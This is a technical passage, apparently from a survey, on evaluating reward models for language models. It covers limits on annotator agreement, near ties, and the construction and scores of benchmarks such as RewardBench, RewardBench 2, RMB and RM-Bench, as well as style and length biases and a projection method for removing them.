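Both measures differ from pairwise accuracy. If 52% of people prefer response A and the model predicts 48%, its error is 0.04, but it orders the pair incorrectly. If 95% prefer A and the model predicts 60%, the order is correct and the error is 0.35. A model that gives paraphrases nearly equal scores can therefore predict the votes well while ordering the pairs hardly better than chance, so these results don't conflict with Meta's.

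The sample also has only 26 pairs, so a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8. Because the indistinguishable pairs are paraphrases, the result doesn't extend to subtle-error pairs, whose responses differ in meaning.

Padmakumar and colleagues found a larger difference between kinds of prompt. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. This is consistent with the disagreements over taste in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

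### Do the older agreement figures still hold?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite two older agreement rates, about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers and 72.6% among OpenAI's labelers. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach can be above these rates. When a share p of people prefer the better response, two people agree p² + (1 − p)² of the time, while a perfect model agrees with one person p of the time.

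If p were the same for every pair, 63% agreement would imply a ceiling of 76%, and 72.6% agreement would imply 84%. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would equal the agreement rate. The true ceiling lies between these two extremes, assuming that the people being compared share the same mix of preferences.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, show that a plateau in performance on HH-RLHF need not come from the labels. Ten language models trained on the text alone stayed below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where chance is 0.5. Adding four features, including response length and a toxicity score, raised the best result to 0.84 with the same labels.

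Recent studies give little evidence that people now agree more. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 participants matched existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. The experimenters sometimes swapped the two responses after a participant had chosen, and some participants then justified the one they had rejected.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked long research reports from six AI systems, with ties allowed. They agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between the best and worst systems, but only 55.3% of comparisons between the top two. Agreement also fell for closer pairs in Meta's data, though this study had few experts and measured closeness between whole systems, not individual reports.

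Hwang and colleagues also tested a language model as a grader of the reports. It agreed with the experts on 83.7% of comparisons between the best and worst systems, more often than the experts agreed with each other. On the close comparisons, it agreed with them only 43.4% of the time. A perfect predictor of the experts' choices would agree with them at least as often as they agree with each other, so disagreement among the experts doesn't fully explain the grader's failures on close comparisons.

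Near ties are still common in public voting. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) covers 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 on LMArena, a website where users compare responses from two language models. Voters chose "tie" or "both bad" 27.5% of the time. If those voters had been forced to name a winner and had picked at random, a model that predicted all the remaining votes correctly would have had an accuracy of about 86%.

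In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) required annotators to choose between the two responses, and asked three to five people about most pairs. For 22% of pairs, the votes averaged out to no preference. They removed these pairs, along with the 10% on which votes were most spread out. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, largely because the disagreements had been removed. Accuracy on the remaining pairs doesn't measure how a reward model handles near ties.

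Forcing a choice revealed some real distinctions. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference in direct comparison, so equal ratings don't establish a near tie. Weak preferences may also reflect the order in which annotators read the responses. Annotators slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

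Small panels can make the accuracy ceiling look higher than it is. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about graphic designs, has five votes per pair. Averaging the majority's share of the votes gives an estimated ceiling of 0.741. But five random votes per pair would average 0.69 by the same formula, because one side always gets at least three of the five.

### Faults of the model and limits of the labels

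Collecting several labels for each pair helps separate disagreement among annotators from errors by the reward model. A model that matches 55% of the labels has the highest accuracy possible if annotators split 55 to 45, but is 35 points below the maximum if 90% of them agree. Annotator agreement can also indicate how close two responses are during training. In *ResponseRank* (2025), using agreement as a measure of preference strength improved a reward model, but using annotators' response times did not.

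Most mismatches on near ties therefore come from the limits of the labels. The model is still at fault if it consistently favors an irrelevant feature, or if it gives very different scores to two responses that people value equally. When people disagree about a pair because of taste, no order is right for everybody, and a large score gap would misrepresent the majority's taste as a difference in quality. Collecting more votes would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

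Many of the negative gaps in HH-RLHF probably come from mislabeled pairs that the reward models ranked correctly. Pairwise accuracy counts these pairs as model errors.

A reward model is most clearly wrong when it misorders a pair that careful readers would agree on, such as by preferring a prime-factor function that always returns 1. Ordinary preference labels are a poor way to find these errors, because an annotator who overlooks the bug gives the same label as one who prefers the buggy program's style. Running both programs would show which one is correct without relying on annotators.

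## Benchmarks sorted into categories

Many benchmarks for reward models use pairs in which one response is objectively better, such as a working program and a broken one. Researchers collect prompts, obtain two or more responses to each, establish which response is better, and sort the examples into categories such as safety or mathematics. They then measure a reward model's accuracy in each category.

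The main difficulty is establishing which response is better. Some researchers take one response from a strong language model and the other from a weak one. Others use ratings from a language model, run a program that checks the response, or instruct a model to make a mistake. Some of these methods produce much closer pairs than others, and one category can contain several kinds of pairs.

### The four categories of RewardBench

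RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, draws mainly on older test sets. Its four main categories contain 2,985 pairs.

| Category | Pairs | Typical chosen response | Typical rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answer from a strong model | Answer from a much weaker model |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answer that follows the instruction | Well-written answer to a slightly different instruction |
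| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a harmful request, or help with a harmless one | The reverse |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct solution | Solution with an error |

The Chat prompts are everyday requests from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two older tests of chatbots. In 290 of the 358 pairs, the label depends on which model wrote each response. The easiest 100 compare GPT-4 Turbo, which won 97.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with a reference model, with Alpaca 7B, which won 26.5%. Another 95 compare Llama 2 Chat 70B with the weaker Guanaco 13B. These two models' responses have almost the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters), so a bias toward long answers helps a reward model little here. The next 95 compare Tülu 2 70B with an older OpenAI model. The remaining 68 pairs come from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rated each response out of 10. The chosen responses scored 9 or 10 and the rejected ones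 no more than 5.

A strong model sometimes writes the worse answer, so Lambert and colleagues also checked the pairs by hand. They discarded about 10% of the MT-Bench responses, often because both answers in a pair were wrong. But they kept one pair in which the chosen answer is only less wrong than the rejected one. The prompt asks how many times "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph. "Amazon" appears seven times, but the chosen response gives two and the rejected response gives one.

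Chat Hard includes 37 MT-Bench pairs with closer ratings, 7 or 8 for the chosen response and 5 or 6 for the rejected one. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, a test set for language models that judge other models' answers. In 100 of these, the responses come from existing tests of instruction following, and people verified which was better. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning they were designed to fool a judge. In 134 of them, the rejected response answers a closely related instruction from the same dataset. In 92, it answers a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote. In 47, it is a deliberately unhelpful response that GPT-4 wrote to the original instruction. People devised the last 46 by hand.

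In 200 of the Safety pairs, GPT-3.5 refuses a dangerous or offensive request and Dolphin, an "uncensored" version of the open model Mistral 7B, complies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these requests, starting from human examples. Another 136 pairs use questions from Do-Not-Answer, a dataset of requests that a responsible model should decline. Each of these pairs has a harmless response and one labeled harmful in the dataset.

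The other 404 Safety pairs come from XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as how to describe an assassination in a novel. The chosen response refuses the 154 harmful requests and helps with the 250 harmless ones. Several models wrote most of the responses. When none of them refused a harmless request, the researchers used a stock refusal as the rejected response. They also wrote a few of the harmful responses themselves.

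The 250 harmless requests help detect reward models that favor refusal in general. A model that always scored the refusal higher would get about two-thirds of the Safety pairs right. One reward model came close to this, scoring the refusal higher for 93% of the dangerous requests but the helpful answer higher for only 42% of the harmless ones. Another showed the opposite pattern, with 18% and 95% respectively.

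The Reasoning category has 984 code pairs and 447 mathematics pairs. The code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, which provides a working solution and a buggy one for 164 tasks in each of six programming languages. In many of these pairs, the two versions differ by only one or two tokens. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen response is a reference solution and the rejected one is a wrong solution by a version of GPT-4, so the two differ in authorship and style as well as correctness.

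### How the pairs become one score

In Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair has the same weight. Lambert and colleagues treat Reasoning differently because it has more than twice as many code pairs as mathematics pairs. Suppose a reward model gets 90% of the mathematics pairs and 70% of the code pairs right. A plain average over pairs would be

(447 × 90 + 984 × 70) / 1,431 = 76%

but RewardBench gives the two subjects equal weight, so the Reasoning score is 80%.

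The overall score is a weighted average of the four categories and a fifth, Prior Sets, which has half the weight of the others. Prior Sets contains about 17,000 pairs from older preference datasets, mostly with human labels. Lambert and colleagues give it less weight partly because those labels are noisy.

The categories differ in size but count equally toward the overall score. One Chat pair therefore affects the score 5.5 times as much as one code pair, even though the code pairs are much better examples of subtle errors.

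The best open reward model in the original paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety and 97.3 on Reasoning. The Reasoning score shows that reward models can correctly rank very similar programs, at least on this test, whose pairs have flaws. Other models scored as low as 35 on Reasoning, well below chance.

### Different kinds of closeness in one category

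The subsets of Chat Hard contain pairs that are close in different ways. The table gives the accuracy of three models on each subset, in percent.

| Subset of Chat Hard | Pairs | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Starling-RM-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, similar ratings | 37 | 86.5 | 67.6 | 91.9 |
| LLMBar, natural | 100 | 93.0 | 71.0 | 91.0 |
| Answer to a related instruction | 134 | 67.9 | 83.6 | 31.3 |
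| Answer to an instruction by GPT-4 | 92 | 77.2 | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| Deliberately unhelpful answer | 47 | 66.0 | 46.8 | 76.6 |
| Handmade trick | 46 | 69.6 | 71.7 | 47.8 |
| Whole category | 456 | 76.8 | 70.2 | 57.2 |

The MT-Bench pairs here come closest to being near ties. Lambert and colleagues report that most of them differ in style, such as a short answer against a long one, and that the checkers accepted GPT-4's ranking if there was some reason for it. Yet Starling-RM-34B, the weakest of the three models in the whole category, ranked 34 of the 37 pairs correctly.

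That doesn't mean near ties are easy. The labels come from a single judge, GPT-4, and a reward model can learn one judge's consistent preferences even where people would split evenly. The subset is also so small that one pair changes the score by 2.7 points.

Starling did far worse when the wrong answer was written for a related instruction, scoring it above the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. Random error can't push accuracy below 50%, so something about the off-topic answers must have raised their scores. These answers look good on their own, and their flaw shows only when we compare them with the prompt. A reward model whose scores are based mostly on writing quality would make this mistake.

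The Reasoning category also mixes pairs that are close in different ways. Its code pairs are close in wording but far apart in quality, while its mathematics pairs contain two separately written solutions. Safety pairs usually contrast a refusal with an attempt to help, and Xie and colleagues found that such pairs are far apart inside a reward model. A low category score can therefore come from missed bugs, off-topic answers, a bias toward refusals or labels that reflect personal taste, and we need the subset scores to tell which.

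### RewardBench 2 and the choice among four

Malik and colleagues replaced the reused prompts with mostly new ones in RewardBench 2. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests that people typed into a chatbot. In five of the six domains, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones.

Factuality (475 prompts) covers hallucinations and other factual errors. Some of the responses are ordinary attempts, while others come from models told to add subtle mistakes. In one rejected account of cricket, batters receive a "bat-smacking bonus", which doesn't exist. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each set of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also removes some of the subtlest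 errors, because a judge would miss those.

Reward models in the study also had more trouble with errors that models made naturally than with planted ones. A benchmark with only planted errors could therefore overstate how accurate reward models would be in training, where the policy's errors are natural.

Precise Instruction Following (160) adds an exact constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks whether each response obeys it. All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a reward model might have to choose between a poor answer that obeys the constraint and an excellent one that ignores it, and it isn't obvious which should score higher.

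Math (183) covers problems from middle school to college level. Several models answered each question five times, the most common answer became the provisional answer key, and people then checked every item. One prompt is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response classifies it as acute and scalene, while the wrong ones classify it as obtuse, based on the false claim that 80° is more than 90°.

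Safety (450) uses the categories of CoCoNot, an earlier study of when models should decline a request. Malik and colleagues left out types of request that developers disagree about how to handle. Each item has one response that declines, at least in part, and three that comply. Based on this description, a reward model that always favored refusals would do well here, but it would have scored poorly on XSTest's harmless requests in the first version.

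Focus (495) follows LLMBar's method. A language model slightly rewrites each prompt, and answers to the rewritten versions become the incorrect responses to the original. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the incorrect responses discuss its effects on the environment, on international relations and on American public opinion. Ties (102), the last domain, has several correct answers for each prompt and a separate scoring rule.

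With four responses to choose from, guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. The new format also lowers the scores of good models. If a reward model ranks the correct response above any one incorrect response 80% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it ranks the correct response above all three

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51% of the time.

The three comparisons aren't independent, because each includes the correct response. If the reward model scores that response too low, it may lose all three. Random guessing picks the correct response out of four 25% of the time, whereas three independent coin tosses would all succeed only 12.5% of the time. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed with equal variance and independent between responses, 80% accuracy per pair corresponds to 61% accuracy among four responses, and 90% corresponds to 78%.

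The best-known result about RewardBench 2 is that leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first version. In the calculation above, the change of format alone lowers scores by 12 to 19 points, even with each comparison as easy as before. The new prompts may well be harder too, but we can't tell how much harder from the drop in scores.

### Scoring near ties

The Ties domain is unusual because it tests whether a reward model treats equally good answers as equal. Malik and colleagues combine two tests in a weighted score. The accuracy test requires every correct answer to score above every incorrect one. The margin test checks whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread of scores among the correct ones.

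Suppose a reward model scores three correct colors of the rainbow at 3.0, 2.1 and 1.8, and the highest-scoring wrong answer at 1.5. Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, so the model passes the accuracy test. But it fails the margin test, because the correct answers are spread over 1.2 points (3.0 − 1.8), while the lowest of them is only 0.3 points above the wrong answer (1.8 − 1.5).

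It would pass if the correct answers scored 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, because their spread would be 0.2. Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't change the result, because both gaps would also grow tenfold. This makes the test fair for reward models that use different scales.

The Ties score uses only prompts whose answers are either right or wrong, so a model that scores well may still have a strong bias when comparing two good essays.

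### The results on RewardBench 2

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with eight billion parameters, has the highest average in Malik and colleagues' table, at 84.1. The table below compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google used as a generative reward model.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
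| Precise Instruction Following | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The smaller Skywork model scores higher on average, but Gemini is 12 points ahead on mathematics, perhaps because it can work through a problem before judging the answers. Neither does well on exact constraints, where one forbidden letter can make an answer wrong. But Skywork gets a nearly perfect score on Focus, where the wrong answers cover a different topic.

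The average weights each domain equally, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. The comparison between the two kinds of model also depends on how the researchers used Gemini. They tried having each generative model pick the best of four responses or rate each response from 1 to 10, then reported whichever method worked better. The ratings were often equal, and a correct response that shared the top rating earned only partial credit.

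RewardBench 2 was still in regular use in September 2026, when *Diffusion Reward Models* treated it as one of five standard benchmarks. The paper's results show that reward models with similar scores on the original RewardBench can score quite differently on RewardBench 2. Two of the older models, Eurus-RM-7B and Starling-RM-34B, scored 81.6 and 81.4 on the original, but 58.1 and 45.5 on RewardBench 2.

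Starling's trouble with off-topic answers probably contributed to its larger fall. Focus uses the same method as the LLMBar pairs that Starling usually misordered, and now the correct answer has to outscore three such distractors. In the original overall score, strong results on Chat, Safety and Reasoning had made up for this weakness.

Malik and colleagues also noticed that scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first version. If so, those models' scores on the first version partly reflect that tuning.

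### More scenarios and smaller differences

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses narrower categories than the six domains, sorting its prompts into 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios. The helpfulness scenarios fall under 12 tasks, such as translation and role-playing, and the harmlessness scenarios include privacy and violent crime. Fourteen language models answered prompts from real users. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features a good response should have, then rated the responses on a five-point scale.

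The researchers formed more than 18,000 pairs from responses whose ratings differed, but by less than 2.5 points. This excludes the easiest pairs but keeps many that GPT-4 rated nearly equal. Unlike the pairs in RewardBench 2, these have no objective answer in most scenarios. Human annotators who judged a sample agreed with GPT-4's label on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs.

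Several reward models agree with the labels more often than people do. GPT-4o, for example, matched 81.5% of the helpfulness labels. It may share some preferences with the version of GPT-4 that produced them, in which case its score partly reflects the similarity between the two models. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a different company, matched 83.8%.

RMB also measures how accuracy changes when the reward model has to rank one winner above at least two worse responses instead of just one. GPT-4o's accuracy on helpfulness fell from 81.5% to 63.9%, and the average drop across all 19 models and both goals was about 18 points. The lists vary in length and the pairs aren't exactly the same, so this isn't a clean test of the calculation for RewardBench 2, but the size of the effect is similar.

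A single average would hide a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the ten best reward models, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, with a correlation of −0.57. Eurus-RM-7B ordered 81.8% of the helpfulness pairs correctly but only 69.3% of the harmlessness pairs. Starling-RM-34B ordered 77.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 79.5% of the harmlessness pairs correctly. It ranked third overall, much higher than its results on RewardBench 2 would suggest.

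### Separate qualities inside the reward model

When a reward model scores one answer higher than another, we often can't tell whether that is because the answer was more accurate or merely because it was shorter. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Probing Preference Representations* with a benchmark called MRMBench, which covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

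MRMBench uses single responses rather than pairs. The researchers feed a prompt and one response into the reward model and take the vector h that would normally go into the score layer. Without changing the reward model, they train a small classifier to predict a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect", from h. If the classifier does well on new responses, h must contain information about the quality that the label describes.

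The easy version has two labels for each quality, and the hard version adds a middle one, such as "partially correct". GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best reward model of its size in the main results, averaged 79.6% accuracy on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. Its accuracy fell much more on correctness, from 72.6% to 51.5%, than on harmlessness, from 90.9% to 87.3%.

Some of that drop comes from adding a third label. But harmlessness also gained a third label, and the classifier still handled it. This suggests that the reward model's vectors reflect degrees of harm much better than degrees of correctness, which matters for subtle errors because a response with one is often mostly correct.

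However, a good result on MRMBench doesn't guarantee good scores. The classifier may find information about correctness that the score layer doesn't use, and the reward model would still misorder the pair. It also isn't always good for the vector to reflect a quality, because a reward model can be biased toward long responses only if it represents their length.

Huo and colleagues argue that MRMBench predicts how useful a reward model will be. They trained ten reward models, used each to train a language model with PPO, and found correlations above 0.8 between the results and the MRMBench scores for each quality. But the ten reward models differed only in which of two language models they started from and in how much training data they used, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. Almost any measure that improves with more data would show a similar correlation among such models.

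### Pairs on which reward models disagree

On most benchmark pairs, two good reward models choose the same response, so the pair doesn't help us tell which model is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for the pairs that divide them most. They took 1,000 prompts, obtained five responses to each, and had ten reward models score them all. They then rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated, for every two reward models A and B and every pair of responses,

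discrepancy = |score gap under A − score gap under B|

If reward model A prefers the first response by 0.5 and reward model B prefers the second by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. For each of the 45 combinations of two reward models, the researchers kept the ten pairs of responses with the largest discrepancy. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better in each of these 450 cases. A reward model won a case if it agreed with Claude and the other reward model didn't. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the wins to rank the reward models.

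The ranking is very different from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, first in Malik and colleagues' table, came last of the ten, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. An older and larger model from the same developer, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came first with 91.6%, although it scored only 75.8 on RewardBench 2.

The last-placed model's rate of 24.9% means that it lost most of its sharpest disagreements with nine particular rivals. Such disagreements may be rare among ordinary pairs, so the rate does not show that the model misorders three-quarters of all pairs. When two reward models prefer different responses, exactly one of them can agree with the judge, so the average rate has to be close to 50%, and the ten rates average 49.9%.

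The rescaling may also affect the result. A single extreme score stretches a model's range, which shrinks the gaps between its other scores after rescaling. The largest discrepancies will then mostly be pairs that its opponent scores far apart, and the model with the stretched range will have little effect on which pairs the contest includes.

The ranking did, however, stay nearly the same in five runs with different prompts and responses, while rankings from randomly selected pairs varied much more. On 200 of the selected pairs, Claude agreed with the majority vote of three researchers 94.5% of the time. So people mostly agree on these pairs even though reward models disagree, which makes the pairs different from the near ties in human preference data.

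Luo and colleagues also trained a reward model further on 4,500 pairs they selected this way, and tested it on RewardBench 2. They report that its overall score rose from 56.8 to 59.9, but the six domain scores they list average 58.0, which makes the gain 1.2 points instead of 3.1. The Ties score rose by 7.1 points and Math by 4.5, while Focus fell by 5.4.

Some of the disagreements still look like matters of taste. One prompt is about what will happen if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. According to both responses, it might survive a short fall, the others wouldn't follow, and a 1958 Disney film spread the myth of mass suicide. A Skywork reward model preferred the shorter response and Claude preferred the more detailed one. This counts as a loss for the reward model in the contest, but a reader who wanted a quick answer could reasonably prefer the shorter response too.

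## Tests with edited responses

The two lemming answers differ in length, detail and wording, so we can't tell which difference affected a reward model's scores. To isolate one difference, researchers change only one thing in a response and compare the scores of the original and edited versions. If nothing else has changed, the edit caused any difference in score. Some edits, such as inserting an error, should change the ranking, while others, such as adding headings or rephrasing a sentence, shouldn't.

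### How RM-Bench combines errors with styles

RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat sentences, uses both kinds of edit. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most of its pairs, so a reward model can't do well just by recognizing the stronger model's writing. Liu and colleagues obtained the errors differently in each domain.

After seeing 23 examples of how to corrupt a sentence, GPT-4o inserted an error into a correct answer to each of 183 factual chat prompts. One example gives the human knee a third cruciate ligament, which doesn't exist. People checked that the original answers were correct and that the edited ones contained the error.

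Each of the 529 mathematics problems and 228 coding tasks has one right and one wrong solution, chosen from several that GPT-4o generated. Answer keys and unit tests determined which solutions were right. One task asks for a function that rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The wrong solution uses Python's built-in `round`, which turns 14.5 into 14 instead of 15. GPT-4o made these mistakes naturally, but the two solutions can also differ in other ways.

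The 441 safety prompts are the least controlled. For 284 harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer, so the two responses have little in common. For the other 157 requests, which sound alarming but are harmless, the rejected response is a needless refusal.

Each response exists in three styles. GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a plain detailed version, then summarize that version to make a short one. In chat, the average correct answer shrinks from 423 tokens to 351 and then to 40. In code, it shrinks much less, from 664 to 628 and then to 503, because the program has to stay.

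### Reading the three-by-three table

For each prompt, Liu and colleagues pair each of three versions of the right answer with each of three versions of the wrong one, which makes nine pairs. They sort these pairs by whether style favors the right answer or the wrong one.

| | Rejected: short | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
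| Chosen: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Chosen: detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average of the three diagonal cells, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy comes from the cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy comes from the cells above it, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The overall score is the average of these three accuracies.

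A model that always picked the more elaborate response, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as that of a model that guessed every time and scored 50% on all three.

Two models in the original results come fairly close to these extremes. A Tülu 2.5 reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena scored 87.0, 54.2 and 15.5, while SteerLM 70B scored 48.3, 54.9 and 54.3. Their averages are almost the same, 52.2 and 52.5, but only the first model would consistently push a policy toward longer and more heavily formatted answers.

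### The 2024 results and accuracy below 50%

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested, at 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones.

That last figure is close to chance only because it averages very different results. The model's hard accuracy was 33.9% on chat, 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, which, given the average, implies about 93% on safety. It could tell a refusal from a harmful answer in any style. In the other three domains, it preferred the wrong answer about twice as often as the right one.

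Random error can't explain a score of 28%, just as it couldn't explain Starling's low scores on off-topic answers. Style is the obvious candidate, because the Skywork model scored 65.9% on the same mathematics problems when the styles matched and 87.6% when style favored the right answer. Some of the errors affected the model's scores, but style usually affected them more when it favored the wrong answer.

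We can estimate by how much. Suppose correctness adds c to the score gap, a more elaborate style adds b, and the remaining error in the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Then

easy = Φ(c + b), normal = Φ(c), hard = Φ(c − b)

The three mathematics accuracies correspond to 1.16, 0.41 and −0.57, so c (correctness) is about 0.4 and b (style) is between 0.7 and 1.0. Style therefore counted roughly twice as much as correctness.

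High hard accuracy doesn't prove that a model detects errors, because a bias toward plain answers also raises it. SOLAR-10.7B had the highest hard accuracy among the top 20 models, 69.4%, but scored only 57.5% on easy pairs. On mathematics problems where the responses had matched styles, it scored 52.3%, barely better than guessing. Normal accuracy measures error detection better, and the difference between easy and hard accuracy shows how much style affects a model's scores.

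The bias can also vary by domain within one model. Style had little effect on InternLM2-20B's mathematics scores, which were 64.9% on easy pairs and 67.4% on hard ones. On chat, the model scored 92.4% on easy pairs and 23.7% on hard ones.

Training data probably explain much of this. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the longer response wins 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. If length were the only clue, the best-fitting score gap would be 0.24 to 0.53 in favor of the longer response. A preference that small hardly affects obvious pairs, since 99-to-1 agreement corresponds to a gap of 4.6. But if a model's scores reflect only 5% of a true gap of 3, as in the earlier calculation, the error lowers the score by just 0.15, so the preference for length can decide close pairs.

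### How far newer models have closed the gap

The best reward models now score far higher. The table compares the 2024 leader with models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and two sizes of E-GRM from *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026). E-GRM is a generative reward model that writes out its reasoning only when its quick answers disagree.

| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
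|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 74.4 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| E-GRM 7B | 70.1 | 79.5 | 71.3 | 59.5 |
| E-GRM 14B | 76.4 | 82.9 | 77.7 | 68.5 |

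The strongest model's hard accuracy is only 4 points below its easy accuracy, compared with a 42-point difference for the 2024 leader. The strongest model's normal accuracy is also 22 points higher than the 2024 leader's, so it is better at detecting errors as well as less sensitive to style.

The new Skywork models were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, and the 40M version was also trained on pairs that the curation had rejected, with their labels reversed. The data can't fully explain the models' hard accuracy, because the Qwen3-8B version scores 16 points lower than the standard Llama-3.1-8B version, even though both were trained on the same 26 million pairs and have about the same number of parameters.

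E-GRM 7B has the same average score as the 2024 leader, but it is 13 points better on hard pairs, 9.5 points worse on easy ones and 3 points worse on normal ones. The difference seems to come from a weaker preference for style rather than better detection of errors.

Many recent reward models still score much lower. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter generative model to list criteria and compare the responses on each one. It averaged 75.7% on RM-Bench, with 93.9% on safety, 73.4% on mathematics, 71.2% on chat and 64.2% on code. None of the 18 models in their comparison, which leaves out the second Skywork series, scored above 67% on code. The two models in *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) averaged 68.8% and 68.1%.

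Hard accuracy can also rise without the model getting better at noticing errors. Wang and colleagues estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. They then retrained the model with weights chosen to make it worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and normal accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1%.

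The retrained model relied less on style but was no better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones when the styles matched. Because the weights came from losses on RM-Bench, that benchmark isn't an independent test of the gain on hard pairs. A more detailed target, which treated the domains separately, raised average accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

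### When a correction goes too far

Efforts to remove a preference for long responses can also create a preference for short ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the second Skywork series, on correct and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They then had a language model pad the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the answers.

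An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the concise solutions, but chose the correct one much more often after it was padded. Several of the newer models preferred the wrong solution more often once the correct one was padded. RM-Bench's hard pairs can't reveal this bias against length, because the longer answer in them is always wrong. The bias would instead lower accuracy on the easy pairs.

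A hedge has a similar effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge, though a careful reader would prefer the hedged one.

Their remedy uses the vector h that goes into the score layer. They average h over hedged answers and over direct ones, take the difference between the two averages, and scale it to length 1 to get a direction p. They then remove that direction from every response's vector:

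h′ = h − (p · h)p

Since the score is w · h + c, this amounts to replacing the weights w with w − (w · p)p, so changes in h along p no longer affect the score. The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The same correction for length lowered that average to 69.3%.

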